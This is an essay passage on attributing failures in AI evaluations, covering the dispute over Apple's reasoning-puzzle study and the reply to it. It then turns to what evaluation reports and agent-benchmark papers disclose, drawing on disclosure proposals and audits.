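A public argument in 2025 shows how hard it can be to attribute failures even without agents and tools. That June, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, and the shortest solution for *n* disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, which the researchers interpreted as a limit on the models' reasoning.

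*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with the model Claude Opus listed as co-author, attributed the models' failures to the test. Another of Apple's puzzles involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, with limits on who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. The reply also argued that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi could exceed the models' output limit, and reported that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves.

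The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and a reference solution would have exposed the problem before any model ran. The rest of the reply was weaker. It estimated that output length grows with the square of the number of moves, but the length of a plain list grows only in proportion to the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. That is well below the 64,000-token limit, though the models' reasoning also counted towards the limit, and models were already failing at about ten disks. Asking for a program also changed the task, since a model may remember a famous short program without being able to carry out thousands of moves. Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged that it contained mistakes.

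Neither side's explanation covers all the failures. Scores of zero on impossible puzzles don't measure reasoning, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. To test properly whether the output limit causes failures, an evaluator would keep the same puzzle and let the model give its moves in instalments.

### What a report should disclose

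Outside readers can't carry out these checks unless the report contains enough information. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation based on AI evaluations should require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind them, with review by independent experts.

In tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, failure is the reassuring result. If a model fails a simpler substitute task, the developer infers that it can't do the dangerous one either. This inference assumes that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the substitute, and that the evaluators got the best performance the model was capable of. A developer who readily finds excuses for failures on a capability benchmark has an incentive to accept failures here, since investigating them might reveal that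 the model is dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. That is a drastic remedy, because they believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Disclosure is useful even without a halt, because a reader who knows that evaluators used a weak scaffold can give a failed test less weight.

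Existing rules leave most of the detail to developers. El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of some general-purpose models to use standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation protocols but doesn't specify what the protocols should contain. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the provider supply evidence of the system's capabilities and known limitations, and that the organisation deploying it justify relying on that evidence in its own setting. The paper also warns that a completed checklist doesn't establish that the evidence supports the claim.

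For an agent evaluation, a useful report would include:

- the claim, and the help, tools, software versions and limits that the agent had
- the number of runs that the evaluator repeated or excluded for each agent, with reasons
- the measures that kept runs separate, and the groups to which related tasks belong
- each task's results, and the scores before and after the removal of faulty tasks
- the rules for reviewing runs, the people or models that applied them, and how many passes and failures they checked

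The logs should accompany the report where possible. Developers worry that publishing them would leak answers into training data or reveal trade secrets and private information. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access to the rest. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults, so that evaluators don't have to rediscover them, as they had to with the airline tasks.

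*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format that covers the evaluators as well as the test. An audit card lists who the evaluators are, their expertise, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. It also includes the justifications, assumptions and limitations for each item. Pay and access matter when a failure is disputed, because an evaluator who depends on the developer may find it easier to blame the benchmark than the system.

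One study scored 20 reports on AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was absent, 1 if the report covered it minimally and 2 if thoroughly. Limitations averaged 1.30 but assumptions only 0.56, and no report covered its assumptions thoroughly. The evaluators' access and resources averaged 0.35, and their selection and pay 0.15. These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluators did the work.

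Papers that introduce agent benchmarks also leave out a lot. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two scores on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which score to cite. They then audited eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older static benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions, scoring each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas.

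| What the paper should disclose | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Without the extra area for scaffolds and environments, the agent papers' average would drop slightly, to 0.36, by Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures. So that area isn't pulling the average down, contrary to their suggestion. The gap comes from the areas covering the benchmark's details, cost and types of failure. None of the eight agent papers reported what its runs cost, and none identified its software environment precisely enough for another evaluator to recreate it.

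The best of the eight, AgentBench, sorts its runs into five outcomes, including invalid actions, invalid formats and reaching the limit on context or turns. With counts like these, a reader can see how many failures came from a limit and how many from a wrong move, and decide which to investigate first.

The audit is a pilot, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass. Several scores were close calls, and four static papers are too few for a reliable comparison. Most of the papers introduce benchmarks from before 2025, so the averages may not reflect how developers report results for current agents.
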